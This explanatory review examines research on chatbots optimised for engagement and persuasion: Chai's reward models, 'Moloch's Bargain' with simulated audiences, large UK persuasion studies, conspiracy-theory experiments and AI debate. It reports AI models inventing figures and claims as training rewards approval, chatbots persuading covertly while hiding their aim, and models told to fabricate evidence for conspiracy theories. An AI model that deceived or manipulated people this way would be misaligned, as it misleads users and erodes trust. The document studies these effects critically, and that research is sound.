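The researchers trained a small reward model to read the recent conversation and predict the label. The chatbot then used best-of-n at every turn, with GPT-J drafting four candidate replies. Drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it took more computing power and could slow the chatbot down. One extra second of delay made conversations 3% shorter.

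#### Conversation length and retention

Chai's main goal was retention, the share of new users who were still active on day 30. Measuring it takes a month and risks driving people away if the new version is bad. The researchers therefore used a quicker substitute:

mean conversation length = number of user messages / number of conversations

They normally measured this for about twelve hours and ran the month-long retention test only on reward models that beat the previous record for length. The paper's main results are conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, from A/B tests with groups of 10,000 new daily users.

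The abstract presents the longer conversations as the source of the better retention, but these two figures come from different tests. One month-long test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| Not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
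| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The model that produced the longest conversations improved retention least, so Chai would have picked the worst of these three for its own goal if it had chosen by conversation length. The model that avoided retries barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. The difference in retention between it and the combined model is within the margin of error. The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users had stayed without a reward model, about 13 would have stayed with the best one.

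None of these tests measured accuracy, and Irvine and colleagues did not estimate how it correlates with predicted engagement. Their study therefore can't show whether training for engagement made the chatbots less truthful or whether the method is safe.

### When a good answer ends the conversation

The method makes sense for entertainment. People come to Chai for stories and role-play, and a user is the best judge of whether a story is fun. Nobody is worse off if a pirate character invents an island. A user who keeps pressing the retry button is plainly not enjoying the story. One who comes back the next day probably is, though people also return to things they later regret spending time on.

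Advice is different because a good answer often ends the conversation. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which bus goes to the hospital on Sundays, gets the right number and leaves to catch it. Under Chai's first kind of label, that reply is a failure. If the chatbot instead names a bus that doesn't run on Sundays and the user writes back to object, the wrong answer counts as a success. Kohavi and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite for Bing, where they wanted users to come back often but finish each task with few queries.

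The retry label would catch some of these errors, since a user who spots a wrong bus number may ask for another reply, but it can't catch an error that the user believes. It could also penalise a correct answer that the user dislikes, such as a warning to see a doctor, if the user retries until they get a more comforting reply. The risk depends on what people ask rather than on the type of app. Chai's characters include mentors, and a user may well ask one about a real problem.

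Companies can use signals other than engagement. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later added a model trained on user surveys to the ranking of Reels, its short videos. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Meta presents the survey data as showing people's real preferences, unlike engagement signals. The surveys address the problem of videos that people watch but don't want, but people can also sincerely want a video that misleads them.

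Developers can also read replies instead of counting them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2026) describes a training method that uses people's replies to an unsatisfactory answer to produce a better one. A complaint about the wrong bus is then used to correct the chatbot rather than counted in its favour. Models trained this way followed instructions better, and similar feedback also improved their results on reasoning tests. But the method only works if users notice the mistake, and someone waiting at the bus stop may not notice until after the chat has ended.

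## Language models trained to win simulated audiences

Chai measured whether its training made people talk longer, but not whether it made the chatbots less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to please an audience played by another language model. They measured the models' success with this audience and compared how often the models wrote false or harmful things before and after training.

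El and Zou released the paper in October 2025, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, listed it in 2026. Its best-known result is that a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, though both numbers are easy to misread.

The Moloch of the title is an ancient god said to have demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the reference to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom, in which competitors give up things they value because their rivals do. The experiment had no such race, because each model learned from contests between its own drafts, without pressure from a rival.

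### An audience of film characters

El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for three writing tasks:

- **Sales:** a pitch based on an Amazon product description.
- **Elections:** a campaign statement based on the biography of a candidate for the US Congress.
- **Social media:** a post based on a news article and meant to get as many likes as possible.

The instructions for each task told the model to stay faithful to its source.

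OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters from popular films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing texts and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like, and the majority decided the winner. When judging posts, the characters did not see the news article the posts were based on, so they could not check whether a number in a post was right.

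The researchers trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the winning drafts, which amounts to training it on the results of best-of-n with two candidates. Text feedback also trains the model to reproduce the comments that the characters made while choosing. Unlike a vote, a comment can explain what was wrong with a pitch. El and Zou warn that the model may just pick up the audience's style, and that the audience may then prefer the model's pitches because they sound like its own writing.

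One product was a case for a sports watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. The model trained on winners praised "high-quality materials", and the model trained with feedback called the case silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

In another example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model gave no figures. The model trained on winners gave both figures correctly, so its post was more informative as well as more popular. The model trained with feedback wrote that 80 people had died.

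### What the 7.5% and the 188.6% mean

The "engagement boost" comes from contests between a trained model and its untrained version. If training made no difference, each would win half the time.

| Share of contests won by the trained model | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on winners | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
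| Llama, trained on winners | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

The 7.5% is the gap between 57.5% and an even split. It doesn't mean posts got 7.5% more likes, because the characters could only choose one of two posts.

To measure the harm, El and Zou asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe, about each text. The next table shows how often GPT-4o flagged texts before and after training with text feedback.

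| Share of texts flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.22% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

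The 188.6% figure is the relative increase in Qwen's disinformation rate, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The headline compares it with a win-rate gain measured in percentage points. Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 15%, and its disinformation rate rose by 3.1 points, or 189%. Almost tripling the rate of disinformation is bad by either measure, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check.

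Flagged content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and probe. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which became less common while the posts became more popular. Even so, the trained Llama was flagged more often than the trained Qwen.

Some of the increases are tiny. The headline 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for sales is an increase for Llama from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,000 to 26. El and Zou ran each test three times. Two of Llama's results were 2.54% both before and after training, and the other rose from 1.76% to 2.73%.

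#### Numbers from different models

In the paper's abstract, only the social media figures describe a single trained model. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the gain comes from the Llama model trained on winners and the rise from the Llama model trained with feedback. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, but the vote gain comes from Llama and the other two figures from Qwen.

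This doesn't consistently exaggerate the problem. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language, so one correct figure is higher and the other is lower.

Disinformation on social media rose by 139.2% and 188.6% for two of the four trained models and fell by 14.7% and 28.9% for the other two, an average increase of 71.1%. El and Zou have also given this average as 47.4%, apparently because they counted the two untrained models as zeros and divided by six instead of four.

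Both averages describe the posts poorly, because Qwen started from such a low rate that a small rise becomes a very large percentage increase. On average, 4.7% of posts from the two untrained models were flagged for disinformation, compared with 5.2% from the four trained models, a relative increase of about 11%.

### What GPT-4o counted as disinformation

The disinformation probe checks whether a text introduces "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that its source does not explicitly contain. This catches the 80 deaths in Quetta. "Numbers not in the source" would be a more accurate label, because the probe would also flag a correct population figure from the model's training data and would miss a false quotation or an invented motive.

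The probe also counts the posts that contain invented numbers, not the numbers themselves. Suppose the untrained model uses numbers in one post out of ten and the trained model in three out of ten. If both get the same share of their numbers wrong, the trained model's posts will be flagged about three times as often, even though its numbers are just as reliable. The Quetta posts suggest that training can make a model use more numbers. Readers would still see more false numbers, but because the posts were more detailed, not because the model invented a larger share of its numbers. Dividing the invented numbers by all the numbers in the posts would distinguish these explanations.

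The other probes are less closely related to truth. The populism probe looks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an accurate speech can contain. The sales probe checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive business practices, which is poorly suited to testing whether the pitch describes the product correctly.

El and Zou labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. Agreement was lowest for unsafe encouragement, which can be subtle. Half of the examples were positive cases, but almost all real posts are clean. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one clean post in 100, false alarms would make up more than half of the 1.66% of posts it flagged from the untrained Qwen. Ten clean examples per probe are too few to detect an error rate that low.

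### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had no personalities. GPT-4o mini played people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, the models won over this audience at least as well as the original one, but they did not misbehave in the same way.

| Average change across four trained models | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
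|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections: populist language | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the other effects depend on the audience. They suggest that populist slogans and exaggerated marketing appeal to almost everybody, whereas invented claims may have to suit a person's worldview. They may be right, but success did not require invention, since the models won more votes from the second audience without inventing more numbers on average.

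The second experiment also shows how uncertain the 188.6% rise is. The instructions for writing a post do not mention the audience, so an untrained model should invent numbers equally often in both experiments. But 1.66% of the untrained Qwen's posts were flagged in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second. After training with feedback, the rate was 4.79% in both. Measured from the second baseline, the rise would have been 77%.

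The untrained Llama also varied, from 7.78% to 5.86%. That difference is almost as large as its apparent improvement after training, so Llama's exception may not mean much either. The three runs within each experiment differed much less, which made the results look more precise than they are. A Language Log reader complained about the "spurious precision" of the headline figures, and the complaint seems fair.

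### Did the audience reward invention?

Simple arithmetic shows that the characters' preference for posts with invented numbers can explain only part of why the model wrote more of them.

GPT-4o flagged 4.79% of the trained Qwen's posts. If all of those posts had won their contests, instead of half of them, Qwen's win rate would have risen by at most 2.4 points. The other five points or so of its gain must have come from posts that GPT-4o did not flag, so most of the gain probably came from something harmless by this measure, such as livelier writing.

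Selection also has a limit. The newsletter article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the researchers grouped the drafts into pairs and kept the winners. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented number and such drafts always beat clean ones, the share among the winners is

1 − (1 − 0.0166)² = 3.3%

Choosing the better of two outputs can therefore at most double the rate of something rare. Yet Qwen reached 4.0% after training on winners and 4.8% with feedback. If the true starting rate was 2.70%, the limit would be 5.3% and both results would be possible, but only if the characters nearly always preferred invented numbers.

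It seems more likely that the model learned a general style from the winners, such as vivid, detailed writing, and that this style led to more fabrications than the winners contained. Or the training may have made the model less careful, regardless of what the audience preferred.

One result in sales points to the second possibility. Among the Qwen models, misrepresentation increased most in the one trained on winners, from 0.91% to 1.43%. That model won 50.1% of its sales contests, so it apparently became less honest without gaining anything. The numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part, though.

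### The missing comparison

El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A better comparison would include a model trained in the same way, but on drafts chosen at random instead of by the audience's vote. If that model also began to invent numbers, the training itself would be partly responsible. For example, if its rate rose from 1.66% to 3.5%, only the remaining 1.3 points of Qwen's increase could be due to the audience's preferences.

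*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can change a conclusion. The researchers collected about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. To see what would happen if future language models learned from this material, they trained Qwen2.5-14B, another Alibaba model, on the posts. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, using a version where the model must pick the one true answer from several options.

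They also trained a copy of the model on the same number of posts from Reddit, a discussion site for people.

| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | Before training | Light training | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook posts | 36.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit posts | 36.6% | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

The truthfulness score fell by 17.9 points after strong training on AI agents' posts from Moltbook, but it also fell by 15.2 points after strong training on Reddit. After light training, the Reddit model did worse than the Moltbook model. These results are therefore not strong evidence that AI agents' posts in particular make a model less truthful.

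Brach and colleagues also asked an AI judge to rate how well the models' answers fitted human values. The ratings fell most after medium training, from 93 out of 100 before training to 80 with Moltbook data and 75 with Reddit data. The margins of error are wide, and the ratings are not evidence that Moltbook is worse. The researchers conclude that Moltbook is about as risky to train on as other unfiltered social media, apart from specific dangers such as the passwords agents posted there.

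The study tested one model with one truthfulness test. Both sets of posts came from social media, so the results don't show whether training on an encyclopedia would have done similar damage. The study also didn't select posts by popularity, so it didn't directly test the effect of rewarding reactions.

It also doesn't prove that the same thing happened to El and Zou's models. A model's own winning drafts are much like what it already writes, so training on them should change it less than training on thousands of strangers' posts. Text feedback is more concerning because it adds comments written by a different model.

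Comparing the two audiences partly tests whether the choice of winners matters. After training on the film characters' favourites, 4.0% of Qwen's posts were flagged for disinformation, compared with 2.4% after training on the demographic audience's favourites. The method was the same, so the choice of winners may well have mattered. With text feedback, the rate was 4.79% under both audiences, so the method could be responsible for much of the increase. A control trained on randomly chosen winners would take little computing, since one training run takes an hour or two on a single powerful chip.

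### Would people choose the same texts?

The DeepLearning.AI article calls the small number of AI personas "a significant limitation". The twenty personas are film characters, an unusual sample of the public, and GPT-4o mini plays all of them, so they may share its tastes. AI audiences may also be easier to persuade than people. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, describes a separate study in which language models playing voters were more easily persuaded than human participants.

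El and Zou tested one of the sales models on people. They split 49 pairs of product descriptions about evenly between two groups of 20 people and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. After the researchers excluded one inattentive person from each group, the trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation.

The match is close, but it is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent even though about 19 people judged each pair.

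The test also doesn't show that people reward deception. People preferred the trained model's writing, but GPT-4o flagged only about 2.6% of its pitches as misrepresentation. At that rate, 49 descriptions would contain one or two misleading ones.

Unlike the film characters, a real buyer who reads that a watch case is silicone and receives a plastic one can return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish made-up claims, which could reduce the problem. But this helps only when users discover that a claim is false, and misinformation still did well on Facebook, where the reactions came from real users.

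Larger models might behave differently. El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and it also became better at sales, winning 58.1% of contests after training on winners. The service flagged the election task as unsafe and blocked training on it, but allowed the sales and social media tasks. These tests measured only success, so they don't show whether models like this one also become less honest.

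An AI audience may be realistic for some uses. El and Zou point out that people may increasingly let AI assistants shop for them, and sellers would then write for language models. An assistant could be harder to fool than the film characters if it compared each pitch with the manufacturer's specifications. Few human shoppers bother to do this, but a program can do it in seconds.

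## Chatbots trained to change political opinions

Experiments with tens of thousands of real people come closer to showing whether people reward a chatbot for making things up, at least for political opinions. El and Zou could not show this because their voters were simulated.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is the largest of these studies. The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for up to ten turns and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the difference was 9.4 points.

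They also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. One AI model counted the claims, and another, with web access, scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The results agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, with correlations of 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for the scores. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers treated as accurate.

### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

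The researchers trained some of the chatbots specifically to persuade, using two methods on two open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In one method, imitation training, the model learned to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 further conversations. From the conversation so far, it predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change. This is best-of-n with predicted persuasion as the score, and a reply's truth does not directly affect that score.

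| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation training, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The open models shifted opinions by 7.3 points without this training, so the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

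The reward model helped much less with models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. This fits best-of-n selection, where the gain is proportional to how much the candidates vary.

The last row of the table compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer one was much more persuasive and much less accurate. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused either effect, or whether the same part caused both.

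### Information density

Each chatbot also received one of eight persuasion strategies at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The fact-based prompt worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic prompt.

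The researchers then measured each strategy's information density. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by an average of 0.30 points per additional claim. Differences in information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the study.

However, the researchers randomised the prompt, not the number of claims. The fact-based prompt also included instructions to use analogies, address misconceptions and respond to what the user said, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which reused it. The experiment therefore shows that this prompt makes a chatbot more persuasive, but not that adding one more fact to a conversation would move anyone's opinion by 0.30 points.

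The reward model's results also suggest that information density is only part of the explanation. Using the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' replies. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, less than a sixth of the 2.32-point gain. Either the reward model mostly picked replies for other qualities, such as better-chosen facts or a clearer style, or an extra claim persuades much more in some conversations than in others.

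### Accuracy under the fact-based prompt

The prompt that told chatbots to rely on facts made some of them less factual.

| Share of claims rated accurate | Fact-based prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the fact-based prompt and fewer than 10 without it. At the accuracy rates in the table, a person would hear roughly 15 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. So the prompt roughly doubled the true information in a conversation and more than quadrupled the false information.

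A plausible reason is that the supply of good facts runs out. Somebody who needs three facts in favour of a flat tax can pick well-known ones, but somebody who needs 25 will resort to half-remembered studies and doubtful statistics. The researchers didn't test this explanation. GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 12 to 16 points between two experiments, about as much as it differed between prompts, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on the circumstances.

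Persuasion and accuracy sometimes increased together. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model was associated with a 1.8-point increase in persuasion. Larger models presumably have more accurate information to draw on. Among the companies' own models, however, larger ones were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model, while the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 points more accurate.

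### Did the false claims persuade people?

A less accurate chatbot may be more persuasive for reasons other than its errors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether errors make a chatbot more persuasive by telling the large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

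This is weak evidence, because the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour. A model that makes ten claims per conversation would make only one more false claim in every four conversations. But a second analysis supports the same conclusion. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. So the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the source of the persuasion.

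The researchers estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information about the user. It would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. It would also make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, even though nobody would have asked the chatbot to mislead.

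### Debating champions against chatbots

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), comes closer to testing information density directly. It compared AI models with people who were good at persuasion. Both chatted by text with members of the public about ten UK policies, and the AI models used the fact-based prompt.

The researchers gave the humans many advantages. They held a tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Later, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The researchers also offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

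| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an individual estimate above the AI average. The debaters wrote replies of 54 words and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI models averaged 294 words and answered in under a second.

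The researchers therefore slowed the AI down. In one condition they made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to an average of 55 words. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The experiment randomised the limit on speed and length, so the researchers know that the limit reduced persuasion. They can't be certain that the missing claims were the reason, because shorter and slower messages also give people more time to think of objections. Two results support the missing claims as the explanation. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, almost twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis,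 the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion.

#### True claims and total claims

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The number of accurate claims explained 75%.

These figures don't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Suppose every claim is equally persuasive, true or false. If one speaker makes 20 true claims and another makes the same 20 plus 10 false ones, the second will be more persuasive. Only the total number of claims predicts this difference, because both speakers make the same number of accurate claims. The total would therefore be the better predictor even if falsehoods had no special appeal.

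If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims. So the result suggests that false claims persuade too. It rests on just 13 averages, and a group that makes many claims usually makes many accurate ones, so the two predictors are hard to separate. But in a more direct analysis, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which supports the same conclusion.

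Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that false answers persuaded people as well as true ones when they were unsure.

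If true and false claims persuade equally well, selecting chatbots for persuasiveness does not favour false claims over true ones. It favours whichever claims are easiest to produce in large numbers, so accuracy depends on the model. In the 2026 study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

#### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Talking with an AI had also led people to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than talking with a professional canvasser did, but neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

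Reaching people is also harder outside a paid survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots covertly tried to change users' opinions during ordinary use and had little success. By contrast, an open conversation with an AI in a survey shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The large effects in this section were therefore measured in people who agreed to discuss a topic and stayed for several minutes.

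### A persuasive chatbot with few errors

More recent evidence shows that a chatbot can persuade strongly while making few false claims. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They used the fact-based prompt and fact-checking method from the *Science* study. Among people who saw no label or warning, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.

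Of the chatbots' 12,681 claims, 95.7% scored above 50 for accuracy. More than half of the rest scored exactly 50, so only about 2% scored below it. GPT-5.6 Terra made about two claims per message, almost three times the average in the *Science* study, with far fewer errors. Readers of the 2025 results might have thought this combination impossible.

The two studies are not a controlled comparison. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues because chatbots had been persuasive on them before, and they did not compare the rise in support with a control group that had no conversation. Their fact-checker also searched the web a year later, when different information was available. They did not train the chatbot to persuade, either. A reward model might still have selected an occasional persuasive falsehood from 12 drafts, although the drafts would have contained few falsehoods.

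The fact-check also could not detect omissions, and the chatbot was prompted to argue for one side and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

#### Warning people about the chatbot's purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed the experiment mainly to test warnings. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew this. For a third group, the warning also quoted the chatbot's instructions to change the person's opinion and to conceal that aim. This cut the average shift in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points.

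People who saw the full warning argued more with the chatbot in their heads, but 95.2% of the claims they heard were accurate, almost the same as in the other groups. They were discounting mostly true information. That may have been sensible, since they now knew it was one-sided, but it means the warning worked against persuasion in general rather than against errors specifically.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

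True facts usually support both sides of a debate about political policy. Conspiracy theories are a harder test for a dishonest persuader, because most are false and most of the accurate evidence is against them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked at why chatbots can talk people out of such theories. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans in total, and in the first they removed one element of the conversation at a time. The standard chatbot lowered belief in the person's chosen theory by 10.9 points. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by 3.8 points. This chatbot relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which apparently didn't make up for the lack of evidence.

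Reducing the amount of evidence had no such effect. In another condition, the researchers told the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible. This halved the word count and cut the claims per conversation from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the standard chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance.

This fits poorly with the estimate of 0.30 points per claim, under which losing about eight claims should weaken the effect by 2.6 points. The experiment was small and could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. Even so, its 95% interval runs from an effect 1.5 points weaker than the standard chatbot's to one 6.9 points stronger, so a loss of 2.6 points is unlikely. Perhaps the first few claims produce most of the effect, and later ones add progressively less. Or it may matter more whether a claim answers the person's own reasons for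 believing, which the chatbot knew because participants had explained them beforehand.

In the conspiracy experiment, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the AI's effect either, whereas the warning about political persuasion did. The political warning also disclosed that the chatbot was hiding its aim, which may have made people more suspicious. The conspiracy experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of its warning.

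#### What happens when the persuader must tell the truth

In the earlier study by Costello and colleagues, requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but not at arguing against them.

First, GPT-4o stopped cooperating in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the restriction. By a rough calculation, the conversations in which it stopped cooperating account for a little under half of the total loss, and its weaker arguments account for the rest.

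So invented evidence helps someone arguing for a false conclusion, while someone arguing for a true one loses little persuasive power by sticking to the facts. This may also explain why the political experiments found no special advantage for inaccurate claims, since both sides of a question such as how to tax income can find plenty of true things to say.

Making up more evidence does not always make a chatbot more persuasive, though. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could make up evidence.

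| Model arguing for the conspiracy | Share of false claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. Among the three models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theories the most. These models differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of false claims. It does show that a model can make half as many false claims as another and be at least as persuasive.

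### When an opponent can answer back

In all these conversations, nobody else was there to expose the persuader's false claims, so they were as useful as true ones. The conspiracy experiments show that exposing false claims can undo their effect. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers had it correct its own false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but preserved the effect of those that had argued against the theories.

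In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had opposing AI models try to convince a judge in the same conversation. They used difficult questions about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The judge had to choose between the two answers without reading the story, which the models could read.

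In a debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could criticize each other's arguments. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In both, a tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

| Share of right answers | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
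| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them draft up to 32 arguments and using the one that another AI model expected to convince the judge. Like the judge, that model had not read the story. This selection method was much like the one in the *Science* study, and it used no information about which answer was right. As the models became more persuasive, judges' accuracy fell with consultants and rose with debaters.

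#### Why the sign changes

A little arithmetic shows how the same selection can have opposite effects. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a consultant's answer when it is right, and b the chance when it is wrong. Since the consultant is right half the time,

accuracy = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − b)

Suppose consultants convince the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, which gives an accuracy of 70%. If selection raises those rates to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 60%. If consultants always convinced the judge, accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Selection improved consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

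In a debate, the judge has to reject one of the two, so only the difference between them matters. Khan and colleagues measured it with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

P(judge picks the right answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the rating of the debater with the right answer minus the rating of the debater with the wrong one. When d is 200 points, accuracy is 76%. If both debaters improve by the same amount, d and accuracy stay the same. In the experiment, selection improved the arguments for right answers more than those for wrong answers, so d grew.

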